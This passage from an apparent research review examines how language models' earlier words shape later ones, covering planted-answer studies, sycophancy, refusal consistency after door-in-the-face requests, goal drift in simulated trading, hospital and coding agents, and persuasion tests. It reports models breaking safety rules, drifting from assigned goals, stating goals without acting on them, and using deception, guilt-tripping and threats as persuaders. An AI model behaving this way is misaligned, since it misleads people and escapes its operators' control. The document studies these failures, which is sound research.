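The effects are also less dependable than the original experiments suggest. Beaman and colleagues (1983), in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies they reviewed showed no effect or the opposite effect. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure*, argued that the procedure sets off several processes, some of which, such as annoyance at a second request, lower compliance.

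Evidence for Staw's finding is also mixed. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Anyone reasoning from people to models therefore starts from effects that are often small and depend on the situation.

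### What could carry over to a model

During a conversation, a model's input includes its own earlier words, though it keeps no self-image between conversations unless a developer supplies one as text. Self-perception theory fits fairly well, because it requires only a record of behaviour and something that draws on that record. Self-justification is harder to transfer. A model has no money or sleep to lose, although one trained on human writing might reproduce the way people defend failed decisions without having their motive.

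A match between an earlier and a later answer does not prove that the earlier one influenced the later one. Suppose a model recommends the water filter in its second reply and again in its eighth. It may have a stable preference, meaning that it would also recommend the filter in a fresh conversation. It may be continuing a pattern, meaning that it repeats a word, format or tone from the transcript regardless of meaning. The match is a commitment effect only if the position taken in the earlier reply pulls the later reply towards it.

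Researchers can rule out a stable preference by planting the model's earlier answer, "yes" in one copy of a conversation and "no" in another. The model's preference is the same in both copies, so any difference in its later answers comes from the planted word. To rule out repetition, they can ask a follow-up question whose consistent answer is a different word. If the model has said "yes" to "Is the filter worth buying?", repetition favours "yes" to "Is the tap water fine without it?", while consistency favours "no".

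### Forcing the first answer

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, planted first answers in conversations with 22 models that have published weights and between 0.5 and 73 billion parameters. The questions concerned 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. A model might receive "Is chess a sport?", then a planted "Yes" or "No" in its own turn, then "Is chess physically demanding?" The main prompt told the model to answer like an adult taking an opinion survey. The conversations in each pair differed only in the planted answer, which was a single token, the unit of text that a model processes.

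Armstrong measured the influence of the planted answer in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

coupling = log-odds of "yes" after a planted "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a planted "No"

If the model answers "yes" to the second question 60% of the time after a planted "Yes" and 40% of the time after a planted "No", the log-odds are 0.405 and −0.405, and the coupling is the difference, 0.81. Coupling is positive when the second answer moves in the same direction as the first and negative when it moves in the opposite direction.

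In 21 of the 22 models, the planted word changed the probability of "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. The direction of the change varied more than the idea of commitment suggests. Most question pairs had positive coupling in all three base models, which have learned only to predict text, but in 15 of the 19 models trained further to follow instructions, fewer than half of the pairs had it.

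Negatively coupled answers can still be consistent, because someone who calls chess a sport may well deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the content of the questions cannot explain everything, because the share of pairs with positive coupling in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was 12% under the survey prompt and 81% under a helpful-assistant prompt. Plain repetition doesn't explain the negative pairs, though it would fit the results for the smallest Qwen3 model, where almost every pair was positive and the planted word moved the probability of "yes" by 71 points.

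Armstrong then traced the effect inside the models. At each token, a model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers that successive layers use and add to. Subtracting the state at a planted "No" from the state at a planted "Yes" gives what Armstrong calls the commitment direction for that question. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling, with rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models. Removing a single direction shared by all topics left at most 17% of the coupling, whereas removing a random direction left between 75% and 106% in the instruction-tuned models.

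Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find out which ones matter, Armstrong copied the outputs of selected heads from the "Yes" conversation into the "No" conversation and measured how much of the coupling this transferred. The ten highest-ranked heads transferred all of it in the base models and in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28% to 40% in the two models with more than 70 billion parameters. Ten random heads transferred at most 10%. Disabling the top ten in the small models made the coupling negative, so the remaining heads had the opposite effect. An intervention on a few heads might therefore work in a small model but miss most of the effect in a large one.

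In two models, the shared direction evidently carries part of a general tendency to answer yes or no, as well as a trace of an earlier answer. Armstrong also removed the direction while the models answered single questions with no history, leaving only the first token untouched to limit side effects. Sixteen of the 19 instruction-tuned models gave the same answer at least 90% of the time, but Qwen3-4B did so only 66% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 60%. Armstrong also warns that answers a model generates itself may leave a different trace from inserted ones. A sales pitch differs from a one-word answer in many other ways too.

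### Reversals that return to the usual answer

Huang and Zhang (2026) show in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a model that changes its answer after a user objects may only be returning to its usual answer, not giving way to the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's views without good reason. They tested eleven commercial models, mostly on 240 short first-person accounts of an action that the model had to call wrong or acceptable. They first sampled each model's verdict 21 times per account to see how consistent it was. Then they replayed a conversation that contained one verdict, with and without a line of objection from the user, and asked for a second verdict.

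Suppose a model calls an action wrong in 80% of fresh samples. If its first verdict in a conversation had no influence on its second, a conversation that happened to start with "acceptable" would switch to "wrong" 80% of the time, even without any objection. On the moral accounts, the models switched far less often than this. Giving a verdict made them more likely to repeat it, even when that verdict was unusual for the model.

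Unusual verdicts, however, changed easily under pressure. Huang and Zhang replaced the model's first verdict with one of its less common samples, then had the user state a fairly confident opinion against it. In nine of the ten models compared, this moved the verdict back to the usual side by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points, and other user messages had almost the same effect. When they instead used another sample of the model's usual verdict, the results barely differed from those with the original text. Many apparent cases of deference are thus a return to the model's most common answer. The same problem affects measurements of stance drift in a persuader, because a later reversal is little evidence of drift if the opening position was unusual for the model. Resampling the first reply a few times would show whether it was.

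The opposing opinion had more effect when the verdict was less settled. It shifted verdicts by about 40 points more on accounts where at least 4 of the 21 samples differed from the majority than on accounts where all the samples agreed.

A persuader's history contains arguments as well as verdicts, so Huang and Zhang's experiments with planted explanations are closer to persuasion. They compared a bare verdict with explanations that the same model had generated for it. Without any objection, the model switched back from unusual bare verdicts at 53% of the rate expected if the earlier verdict had no influence, and at 37% to 40% of that rate when an explanation was attached. Explanations added only about 3 points of protection, on average, against an opposing opinion. Filler text that mentioned careful thought but gave no argument provided a good part of that benefit, so much of it came from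 the explanations' length and form.

An explanation can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. In arithmetic problems, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a worked solution with one corrupted step. When the user disputed the result, the solution reduced the effect of the challenge by 29 to 41 points compared with stating the wrong value alone. The model still corrected the mistake in 38% to 57% of its replies under challenge, and on new problems even the benefit of a correct solution was uncertain. The model somewhat resembles Staw's executives, in that previous work on a bad answer makes the answer harder to abandon. But it does not become more committed to the error after bad news, the part of Staw's result that would matter most for escalation.

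### How training changes the effect

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed the influence of planted verdicts through training. They tested 741 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models from different stages of training, across 30 lines of models. Each checkpoint judged moral accounts after a planted "wrong" in one run and a planted "acceptable" in another. Let *P*(W, n) be the probability that the second verdict is "wrong" after a planted "wrong" and a neutral message from the user, and *P*(A, n) the same probability after a planted "acceptable". Their measure of commitment is

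*κ*ₙ = ½ [*P*(W, n) − *P*(A, n)].

It is 0 when the planted verdict makes no difference and 0.5 when the model always repeats it. The table shows three invented models.

| Invented model | *P*(W, n) | *P*(A, n) | *κ*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often keeps the planted verdict | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Nearly always answers "wrong" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.025 |
| Tends to switch | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The model that nearly always answers "wrong" does so 95% of the time after a planted "wrong" and 90% of the time after a planted "acceptable", so nearly all of its apparent consistency is a stable preference. The formula still cannot separate commitment from repetition, because a model that only copied the last verdict would score 0.5.

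Commitment also equals 0.5 minus the average rate of switching after a neutral message. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, the open model OLMo-3 7B switched 46% of the time, for a commitment of 0.04, so a planted verdict barely affected the next one.

Huang and Cai use the same quantities to break down the effect of pressure. In the finished OLMo-3 7B base model, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a switch by 0.54 compared with the neutral message. Of this, 0.42 came from the second verdict shifting toward whichever side the user named. The remaining 0.12 came from a drop in commitment, meaning the planted verdict had less influence once the user had stated an opinion.

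In most lines of models, this susceptibility appeared before post-training, the stage in which developers train a model on example answers and preferences. Post-training then largely determined which accounts a model switched on. One account describes baking cookies with peanuts for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. An opposing opinion raised the probability of a switch from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own instruction-tuned model, although both come from the same Llama 3.1 base. Armstrong's results also changed after instruction tuning, with negative coupling becoming more common. A commitment effect in one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one built from the same base.

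### Consistency with an earlier refusal

If a model's earlier statements constrain its later ones, a model that has just refused a request should be more likely to refuse the next. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine commercial models with the reverse of the foot-in-the-door procedure. The user makes a large request, the model refuses, and the user then asks for something smaller. In people, this raises compliance slightly. Each of the 60 small requests asked for one critical opinion about a type of real institution. Jordan compared small requests made directly, after a refusal, and after a harmless factual question on the same topic. The table shows how often five of the models complied.

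| Complied with the small request (%) | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

After a refused large request that was related, compliance rose on four of the nine models, all from Anthropic, fell on three and showed no clear change on two. A general tendency to repeat refusals would have lowered compliance on all nine. After an unrelated refused request, compliance rose on two Claude Opus models and fell significantly on five others. On all nine models, though, compliance was higher after the related large request than after the unrelated one.

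Jordan tentatively suggests that a model keeps following the policy it stated when it refused, so the scope of that policy matters. A model that has declined to make a sweeping judgement can still offer a modest opinion without contradicting itself. But if it has declined to produce something usable, such as instructions or code, the same refusal covers a smaller piece of the same thing. This explanation fits the results on refused requests from public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable. No model became significantly more compliant with these requests after the larger request, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often. The explanation is based only on the models' behaviour and doesn't account for why they differ so much.

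Answering the harmless question first lowered compliance with the later request on every model, by 17.8 points on average. This is evidence against a simple foot-in-the-door effect, although the question was not a smaller version of the later request. Gradual requests by users can still weaken refusals. Jordan cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues (2026) in which a commitment treatment raised GPT-5 mini's rate of not refusing objectionable requests from 32.7% to 65.8%.

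If scope matters in persuasion too, an early promise would restrain a persuader only in what the promise covers. A model that has told the customer it will not invent discounts might keep that promise and still appeal to guilt.

### From persistence to escalation

These experiments make it plausible that a persuader's early tactics affect its later ones, but they do not explain why the tactics would get worse. Most of the experiments consist of one planted answer and one further answer, often a single word each. Where the planted answer does influence the next one, it makes the next one more similar to it, so on this evidence a persuader that starts honestly should tend to stay honest.

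A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose the manipulation score of each reply depends on the previous one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* + *b* *x*ₜ

Here *b* is the strength of the pull from the last reply, and *a* is what the instructions and the target's latest message add. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a conversation that starts at 0 goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and levels off at 2. One that starts at 6 goes to 4, 3 and 2.5 and falls towards 2. The pull prolongs the effect of an early manipulative reply, but the scores would climb without limit only if *b* were at least 1, or if *a* kept growing because the target raised new objections or the honest arguments ran out.

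The human experiments include such a push. Freedman and Fraser made the second request larger themselves, and Staw's students received bad news about their investment. In a sales conversation, the equivalent would be a customer who keeps refusing while the model is still under instructions to sell. The planted-answer studies did not give a model a goal and then let its attempts fail, so experiments that give an agent a prepared history of drifting from its task are a closer comparison. The lasting effect of one bad reply in Weilnhammer and colleagues' replacement experiment is consistent with *b* above zero but does not show that *b* reaches 1.

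Researchers could estimate *b* for a persuader by running it twice against the same stubborn target, once after a planted honest reply and once after a planted, mildly manipulative one. If the target's messages are the same in both runs, the gap in manipulation between the runs should shrink with each reply when *b* is below 1, even if both runs become more manipulative. A widening gap would show that manipulation in one reply leads to more of it in the next.

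## Simulations of agents that keep or lose an assigned goal

Experiments with planted answers show that a model's earlier words can influence its later ones. A persuader also has a goal and someone pushing back, and simulations of share trading include both. They also make drift easy to measure, because an agent's purchases show which goal it is following, so no judge has to interpret its words.

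### A fund manager with two possible goals

Arike and colleagues had models manage a portfolio at a fictional hedge fund, Apex Capital. The system prompt set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each step, which represented one quarter, the agent read growth forecasts, looked up emissions and bought or sold shares. The fast-growing companies were the heavy emitters, so the agent could not serve both goals.

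Four kinds of message pushed the agent towards the competing goal. News articles described rivals who did better with the opposite strategy, and emails from investors and staff complained about the fund's direction. Colleagues sent unrelated technical questions as a distraction. After the agent drifted, more articles praised its new direction. No message told it to change its goal. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, such as by describing pension funds that depended on higher returns.

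In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue the opposite goal for up to 64 steps as a means to an end, notice when the fund had reached a target, and then switch to its real goal. The 64-step phase averaged about 91,000 tokens, and the longest complete runs exceeded 140,000. Arike and colleagues scored two kinds of failure, buying the wrong shares and failing to sell wrong shares the agent already held. The second failure was usually larger. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some degree, but newer models have done much better in the same simulation.

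The more lasting contribution is a set of experiments on what causes drift. In the first, the researchers replaced the opening phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was usually far lower than after a real history of the same length, so distance from the system prompt explained little. In the second, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless sentences. Drift grew with the number of meaningless replies, which suggests pattern-matching, a tendency to continue whatever the transcript shows the assistant doing.

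However, an agent that copies nonsense cannot use its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without favouring the other goal. The models that drifted most in the normal test also tended to do worst here, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. In a third experiment, they swapped histories between two models. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history. Sonnet, which had never bought the wrong shares after its own history, bought some after GPT-4o mini's.

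### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon and colleagues repeated the simulation with seven newer model versions. Some were "thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they act. At each step *t*, the drift score is

*GD*ₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S*ₜ − *M*ₜ) / *T*ₜ

where *S* is the money in shares that fit the assigned goal, *M* is the money in shares that fit the competing goal, and *T* is the total budget. A score of 0 means full adherence and 1 means complete drift. Suppose the goal is profit and the agent has $100 million, with $70 million in fast-growing companies, $20 million in low-emission ones and $10 million uninvested. The score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 50/100, or 0.25. Idle money counts half as much as misplaced money, so an agent that buys nothing scores 0.5, the same as one that divides its money equally between the two goals.

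The first experiment ran for 30 steps, with profit as the goal and messages pressing for lower emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models showed no drift apart from small fluctuations.

Menon and colleagues then had each newer model continue one drifted GPT-4o-mini run for ten more steps under the same pressure. This is context conditioning with a whole history of decisions instead of a single planted answer. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the pressure when they started from scratch, but they generally made the drift worse when they continued this run. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Each model also started with GPT-4o-mini's portfolio, so part of its early score comes from shares it did not choose, but that cannot explain why some models bought more of them.

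In the goal-switching experiment, the agent had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then maximise profit. When the newer models worked from their own histories, they consistently recognised when to switch, although some followed the new goal imperfectly. They had more difficulty when they inherited a history in which GPT-4o-mini had already spent ten steps in the second phase. In that condition, only GPT-5.1 reliably reached zero drift within ten steps for both first-phase lengths. The thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only when the first phase lasted 16 steps.

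The goal-reversal experiment used each model's own history. After the model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Sonnet usually noticed the change, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" The experiment shows that a model's past decisions can mislead it even if each one was correct at the time.

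The table summarises three of these experiments and a separate test of obedience, in which the user openly contradicted the system prompt.

| Model | 30 steps of pressure | Takeover of a drifting run | Goal reversal | User contradicts system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Held | Recovered | Switched | Always followed system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Held | Recovered | Switched | Always followed system prompt |
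| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Held | Drifted | Switched | Mostly followed user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Held | Recovered in part | Switched | Mostly followed user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Held | Some drift | Kept old goal | Mostly followed user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Held | Recovered in part | Switched | Mixed |
| Qwen3-235B | Held | Drifted | Kept old goal | Usually followed system prompt |

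Obedience to the system prompt did not reliably predict resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B came third in the obedience test but readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, yet switched goals easily in the reversal experiment. One possible reason is that models treat a direct order, unlike a complaint, as a legitimate change of plan. Sonnet 4.5 did write that its goal had been changed.

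The trading experiments used only ten random seeds each. Even if a model holds its goal in all ten runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence limit. In all the takeovers under pressure, models also continued the same drifting run, so a different history might have produced a different ranking.

### Naming the right goal without acting on it

Models often stated the correct goal but failed to pursue it. In one goal-switching run, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now its sole objective and identified two poorly performing low-emission shares as prime candidates for sale. It then noted that it had no explicit orders to sell, and kept them. Several models likewise invested new money correctly but kept their old holdings.

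Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told the agent to use its whole budget, including money already invested. When they removed that sentence in the takeover experiment, GPT-5-mini no longer followed the goal perfectly, so some apparent drift may come from an unclear instruction. Qwen's prompt included the sentence, so ambiguity is a weaker explanation for its behavior.

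Arike and colleagues found that the goals their older models stated at the end of a run largely matched their behaviour. The newer models could state the right goal while failing to follow it, so a monitor that only asked an agent for its goal could miss the failure.

### Sorting patients in a hospital

To see whether the results held outside trading, Menon and colleagues built a simulated emergency room. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages about deaths and bad publicity pressed it to put the sickest first. The drift score was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order, divided by the largest number possible. If two insured and two uninsured patients are waiting, four pairs can be wrong. If the agent places one uninsured patient first and the other last, two pairs are wrong and the score is 0.5.

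Most newer models again held their goal over 45 steps of pressure, except the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Sonnet 4.5, but their scores fluctuated more. Models also recovered much better after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably in the pressure version. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. These results are less certain than the trading ones because each experiment used five seeds, but they are good evidence that inherited drift depends on the task.

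### Inherited habits in later models

Later studies found that stronger models also pick up habits from a history they did not write. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through sequences of linked tasks, such as shopping for compatible products. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned verification and the budget only slightly more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B when it continued from the small model's history. The small model mentioned them more often when it continued from the large model's history. Replacing the small model's history with a summary weakened the effect and raised the large model's average success rate on the remaining tasks from 23.7% to 29.9%.

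*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested how a weaker model's transcript affects a stronger model that takes over its work. Claude Opus 4.7 took over coding tasks from the weaker Haiku 4.5 with either the full transcript or only the files Haiku had edited. Opus closed 47% of the quality gap between the two models with the transcript and 64% without it. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over from GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 36% and 84%. These experiments measured work quality, not adherence to a goal, but they show that a weaker model's transcript can make a stronger model perform worse even when the state of the task is the same.

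*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model taking over another model's conversation shifts towards its predecessor's style. Most of the shift fades within one or two turns, but some remains after twelve.

### Whether drift keeps growing

*Drift No More?* (Dongre and colleagues) offers a mathematical model in which drift settles at a stable level. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and rises as their predictions differ. The researchers compared small open models with GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for behaviour consistent with the goal. If *D*ₜ is the divergence at turn *t*, their fitted equation is

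*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *c* *D*ₜ + noise.

This equation is the earlier one for manipulation scores, rewritten with *c* = *b* − 1. A negative *c* pulls the divergence towards −*a*/*c*. For Llama-3.1-70B, the estimates were *a* = 15.507 and *c* = −1.049, which put that level at 14.8.

The tests included simulated shop and airline customers and an eight-turn rewriting task in which the user made increasingly strong requests that conflicted with the original instructions. Divergence fluctuated but did not keep rising. This is reasonable evidence against steady growth in short conversations, but weaker evidence for a force that pulls the model back. If the scores varied at random around a fixed average, independently from turn to turn, *c* would be about −1, almost exactly the estimate for Llama-3.1-70B. The level of divergence is also hard to interpret, because a Llama model and GPT-4.1 would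 word their replies differently even if both followed the goal perfectly.

The researchers also tested reminders that restated the goal. For the simulated customers, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised an LLM judge's alignment score from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Reminders lowered the fitted level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for Llama-3.1-70B from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent fall. The estimate for the 8B model is also doubtful because its *c* was −2.44, and any value below −2 makes the equation swing more and more widely instead of settling.

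*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 23 models at different points in a real coding session of 1,242 user turns. It asked each model personal questions, such as which programming language it liked best, and scored whether the model still answered in its usual reserved manner. Here too, many models had changed by the first measurement, and the change did not grow steadily afterwards. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found that a run of earlier verdicts influenced the next one as much after five turns as after fifty.

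Drift did grow in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team that overlaps with Menon's. Coding agents completed 12 tasks under a rule in the system prompt, while comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. One rule required the agent to save time by skipping a repeated security check. GPT-5 mini followed it at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth step. The same model had kept its trading goal for 30 steps. The agents drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Resistance therefore depends on the goal as well as the model, and repeated arguments may be most effective when they support what the model already tends to favour.

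Models can also break an earlier rule when nobody argues against it. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, gave agents a safety rule, such as asking before deleting any email, and returned to the task after a long, harmless conversation. In 12.4% of cases, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule. When the researchers restated the rule with the new request, the figure was 1.0%, the same as in short conversations. This is stronger evidence that reminders help than the results with small models, at least when the problem is applying a rule from much earlier in the conversation.

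### From trading to persuasion

The trading agent does not have to persuade anyone. In some ways it resembles the target of persuasion, because investors argue with it and the score measures whether it gives in. The results are therefore most relevant to goal loss and reversals of a stated position, and offer less evidence about tactical escalation. The investors' emails also come from a prepared set, whereas a real target responds to what the persuader has just written.

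A responsive partner could make an agent more likely to lose its goal. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that in long conversations between models, a measure of agreement rose from 0.279 in the first few turns to 0.688 around turn 20, while rebuttals became less common. A persuader that follows the same pattern would gradually stop arguing.

Shen and colleagues' agents come closer to tactical escalation, since they finished the task but broke a rule. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) reports similar behavior in an office agent at a simulated investment firm, where a manager kept asking it to send a client email to more people. When the system prompt did not say who was eligible, the agent contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. When the prompt did say, the agent contacted ineligible people in either two or four of 15 runs (the paper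 gives both figures), but it still searched beyond the eligible group in every run. A persuader under similar pressure might keep its sales target but loosen its standards of honesty, particularly if the operator never stated them.

Resistance to drift is sometimes undesirable. An agent with a perfect score in the emergency room simulation keeps prioritizing insured patients over critically ill ones, who have a 20% chance of dying at each step. Menon and colleagues point out that current agents struggle to hold a goal over long tasks, which limits how much harm they can do through deception or manipulation. An agent that never drifts would lack that limit and might also resist correction. If an operator tells a persuader to spread a false claim, a model that gives way to good counterarguments is safer than one that holds its position.

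## What models do after they accept a persuasive task

Researchers can use simulated persuasion and negotiation to test directly whether a model keeps its goal but loosens its standards, because they can score its methods as well as the result. Pressure to use harsher methods can come from the model's instructions, a reward for success, or a target who keeps refusing.

### Refusal and conduct in PersuSafety

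Liu and colleagues' PersuSafety test scores refusal and conduct separately. It uses 472 unethical tasks and 100 ethically neutral ones. OpenAI's o1 model drafted the tasks, and human annotators discarded those that seemed implausible. The unethical tasks cover six areas, including health, finance and personal relationships, at three levels of harm. Each persuader receives a role, a goal and the facts, which the target does not know.

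GPT-4o played the target in conversations of up to 15 turns. The persuader could try again after a rejection, and only an acceptance ended the conversation early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged each finished conversation, scoring each of the 15 unethical strategies as 0 (absent), 1 (unclear) or 2 (clearly used).

Mistral-7B accepted most of the unethical tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most but used unethical strategies heavily in the tasks it accepted. Liu and colleagues infer that safety training can teach a model to refuse such tasks without teaching it to avoid unethical strategies once it accepts one.

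That inference is not straightforward, because the models accepted different tasks. Suppose every model averages a strategy score of 1.5 on blatant tasks and 0.9 on milder ones. A model that accepts equal numbers of both averages 1.2, while one that refuses all the blatant tasks averages 0.9, even though the two behave identically on the tasks they both accept. In this example, frequent refusals would lower Claude's score relative to the other models' scores, which would make its high score more striking. But Claude may have accepted the tasks that most invite emotional manipulation, such as family disputes, which would raise its score.

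The neutral tasks allow a fairer comparison because models have little reason to refuse them. When the persuaders knew nothing about the target's weaknesses, Claude averaged 1.29 for manipulative emotional appeals on these tasks and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.47. Differences in what the models refused are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own conversations as well as the other models', which is a harder problem to correct for because it may detect emotional appeals more or less reliably in its own style of writing. Its 92.6% agreement with human annotators is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. The annotators checked scores that the judge had already given, and some strategies, such as the isolation tactics of cults, are easy to rule out in most conversations.

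The task itself requires some of the bad conduct. In one published example, the persuader has to sell a questionable financial plan by overstating its future returns, which means deceiving the customer. Deceptive information averaged 1.81 on the unethical tasks and far less on the neutral ones.

In the same example, the persuader promises guaranteed high returns in its second message and claims in its seventh that clients double or triple their money within a few years. The later claim is more extravagant, but it answers a request for success stories. PersuSafety gives each conversation a single score, so clear deception scores 2 whether it starts in the second message or the seventh. The results are therefore good evidence of a gap between refusal and conduct in models from 2024 or earlier, but not of escalation.

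### Known weaknesses and outside pressure

Liu and colleagues also gave four of the persuaders a description of the target's weaknesses. On neutral tasks, Claude's score for emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. Llama's score for emotional appeals rose from 0.47 to 1.07. On unethical tasks, GPT-4o adapted its tactics to the target, scoring 1.80 for emotional appeals with an emotionally sensitive target and 1.12 with a resilient one.

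The persuader's prompt lists strategies and tells the model to choose among them according to the target's "weaknesses and vulnerabilities". The experiment therefore shows that models will follow an instruction to exploit someone, even for a harmless goal, but not whether they would exploit these weaknesses on their own initiative. Giving them the description without the instruction would test that.

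Another experiment tested how incentives and pressure affected GPT-4o as a persuader on neutral tasks. In one condition it stood to gain from success, and in another it faced pressure such as a deadline or a penalty for poor performance. The table gives the average strategy scores for four kinds of target.

| Condition | Emotionally sensitive | Conflict-averse | Gullible | Anxious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
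| No added incentive or pressure | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gain from success | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Pressure | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Pressure raised the average from 0.24 to 0.29, while the prospect of gain barely changed it. If the average covers all 15 strategies, the increase under pressure is 0.75 points per conversation, less than one extra strategy marked as unclear. More than half of the increase came from conversations with conflict-averse targets, and scores with anxious targets did not change. These results are weak evidence that pressure makes tactics harsher, because they cover only one persuader and have no margins of error.

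### Rewarding success in price negotiations

*EvoEmo* uses a reward instead of a described incentive. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played buyer and seller in 20 negotiations over goods such as furniture, used cars and rental housing. Before each of the buyer's messages, the prompt assigns the buyer one of seven emotions, such as anger or sadness. A table sets the probability of moving from one emotion to the next. An evolutionary algorithm tests a population of these tables, keeps those that earn the highest rewards, and recombines and mutates the rest.

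If the two sides agree on a price, the reward is

*R* = *α* × *b* / (1 + log *e*)

and otherwise it is 0. Here *b* is the buyer's saving as a share of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost, *e* is the number of rounds, and *α* is a constant. With *α* = 1, a buyer who saves half the gap earns 0.19 after five rounds and 0.15 after ten. Nothing in the formula penalises a lie. Between the first and fifth iterations of the algorithm, average savings rose from 11.4% to 41.7%, and the average negotiation shortened from 9.5 rounds to 6.

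In one sample negotiation, a buyer with a private target of $2,700 bargains for a used car listed at $3,000. The buyer offers $1,500, then $2,000, which it calls "literally all I have left after my medical bills". After another refusal it offers $2,300, partly borrowed from a friend, and then complains that $2,500 would leave nothing for groceries. Its pleas become more desperate with each refusal. The buyer appears to be acting out a sadness it was assigned, although the pattern also looks like tactical escalation. One selected dialogue cannot show how often this happens.

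*EvoEmo*'s main claim about manipulation concerns the sellers' tactics, including one seller's threat of a price rise after five rounds. The paper attributes these tactics to its optimisation, but this does not fit the method, because the algorithm changed only the buyer's emotions and rewarded only the buyer's savings. The sellers were unmodified models instructed to sell.

The sellers may use such tactics against any buyer, or the optimised buyers may have prompted the tactics by bargaining harder. Counting how often sellers use them against ordinary and optimised buyers would help settle this, but the paper gives examples instead of counts. It also doesn't score each turn, so its account of sellers starting with mild pressure and escalating when the buyer seems weak is an interpretation.

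Rewarding the persuader itself could still encourage manipulation. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains persuaders this way and measures manipulation in its evaluation, but leaves ethical constraints on the training to future work.

### Newer models and a ban on fabrication

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of the gap between what models refuse to do and what they actually do. One language model tries to persuade another, acting as a reviewer, to approve something it should reject. The cases are a workplace product that breaks data protection rules, software with a hidden flaw, and a scientific report that departs from its registered plan. Each model sends up to four messages.

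Six models played the persuader and three played the reviewer. The persuader's instructions were to "do whatever it takes" to win approval, using persuasion, deception or coercion depending on the condition. In a baseline condition, it presented the proposal neutrally and accepted the reviewer's first decision.

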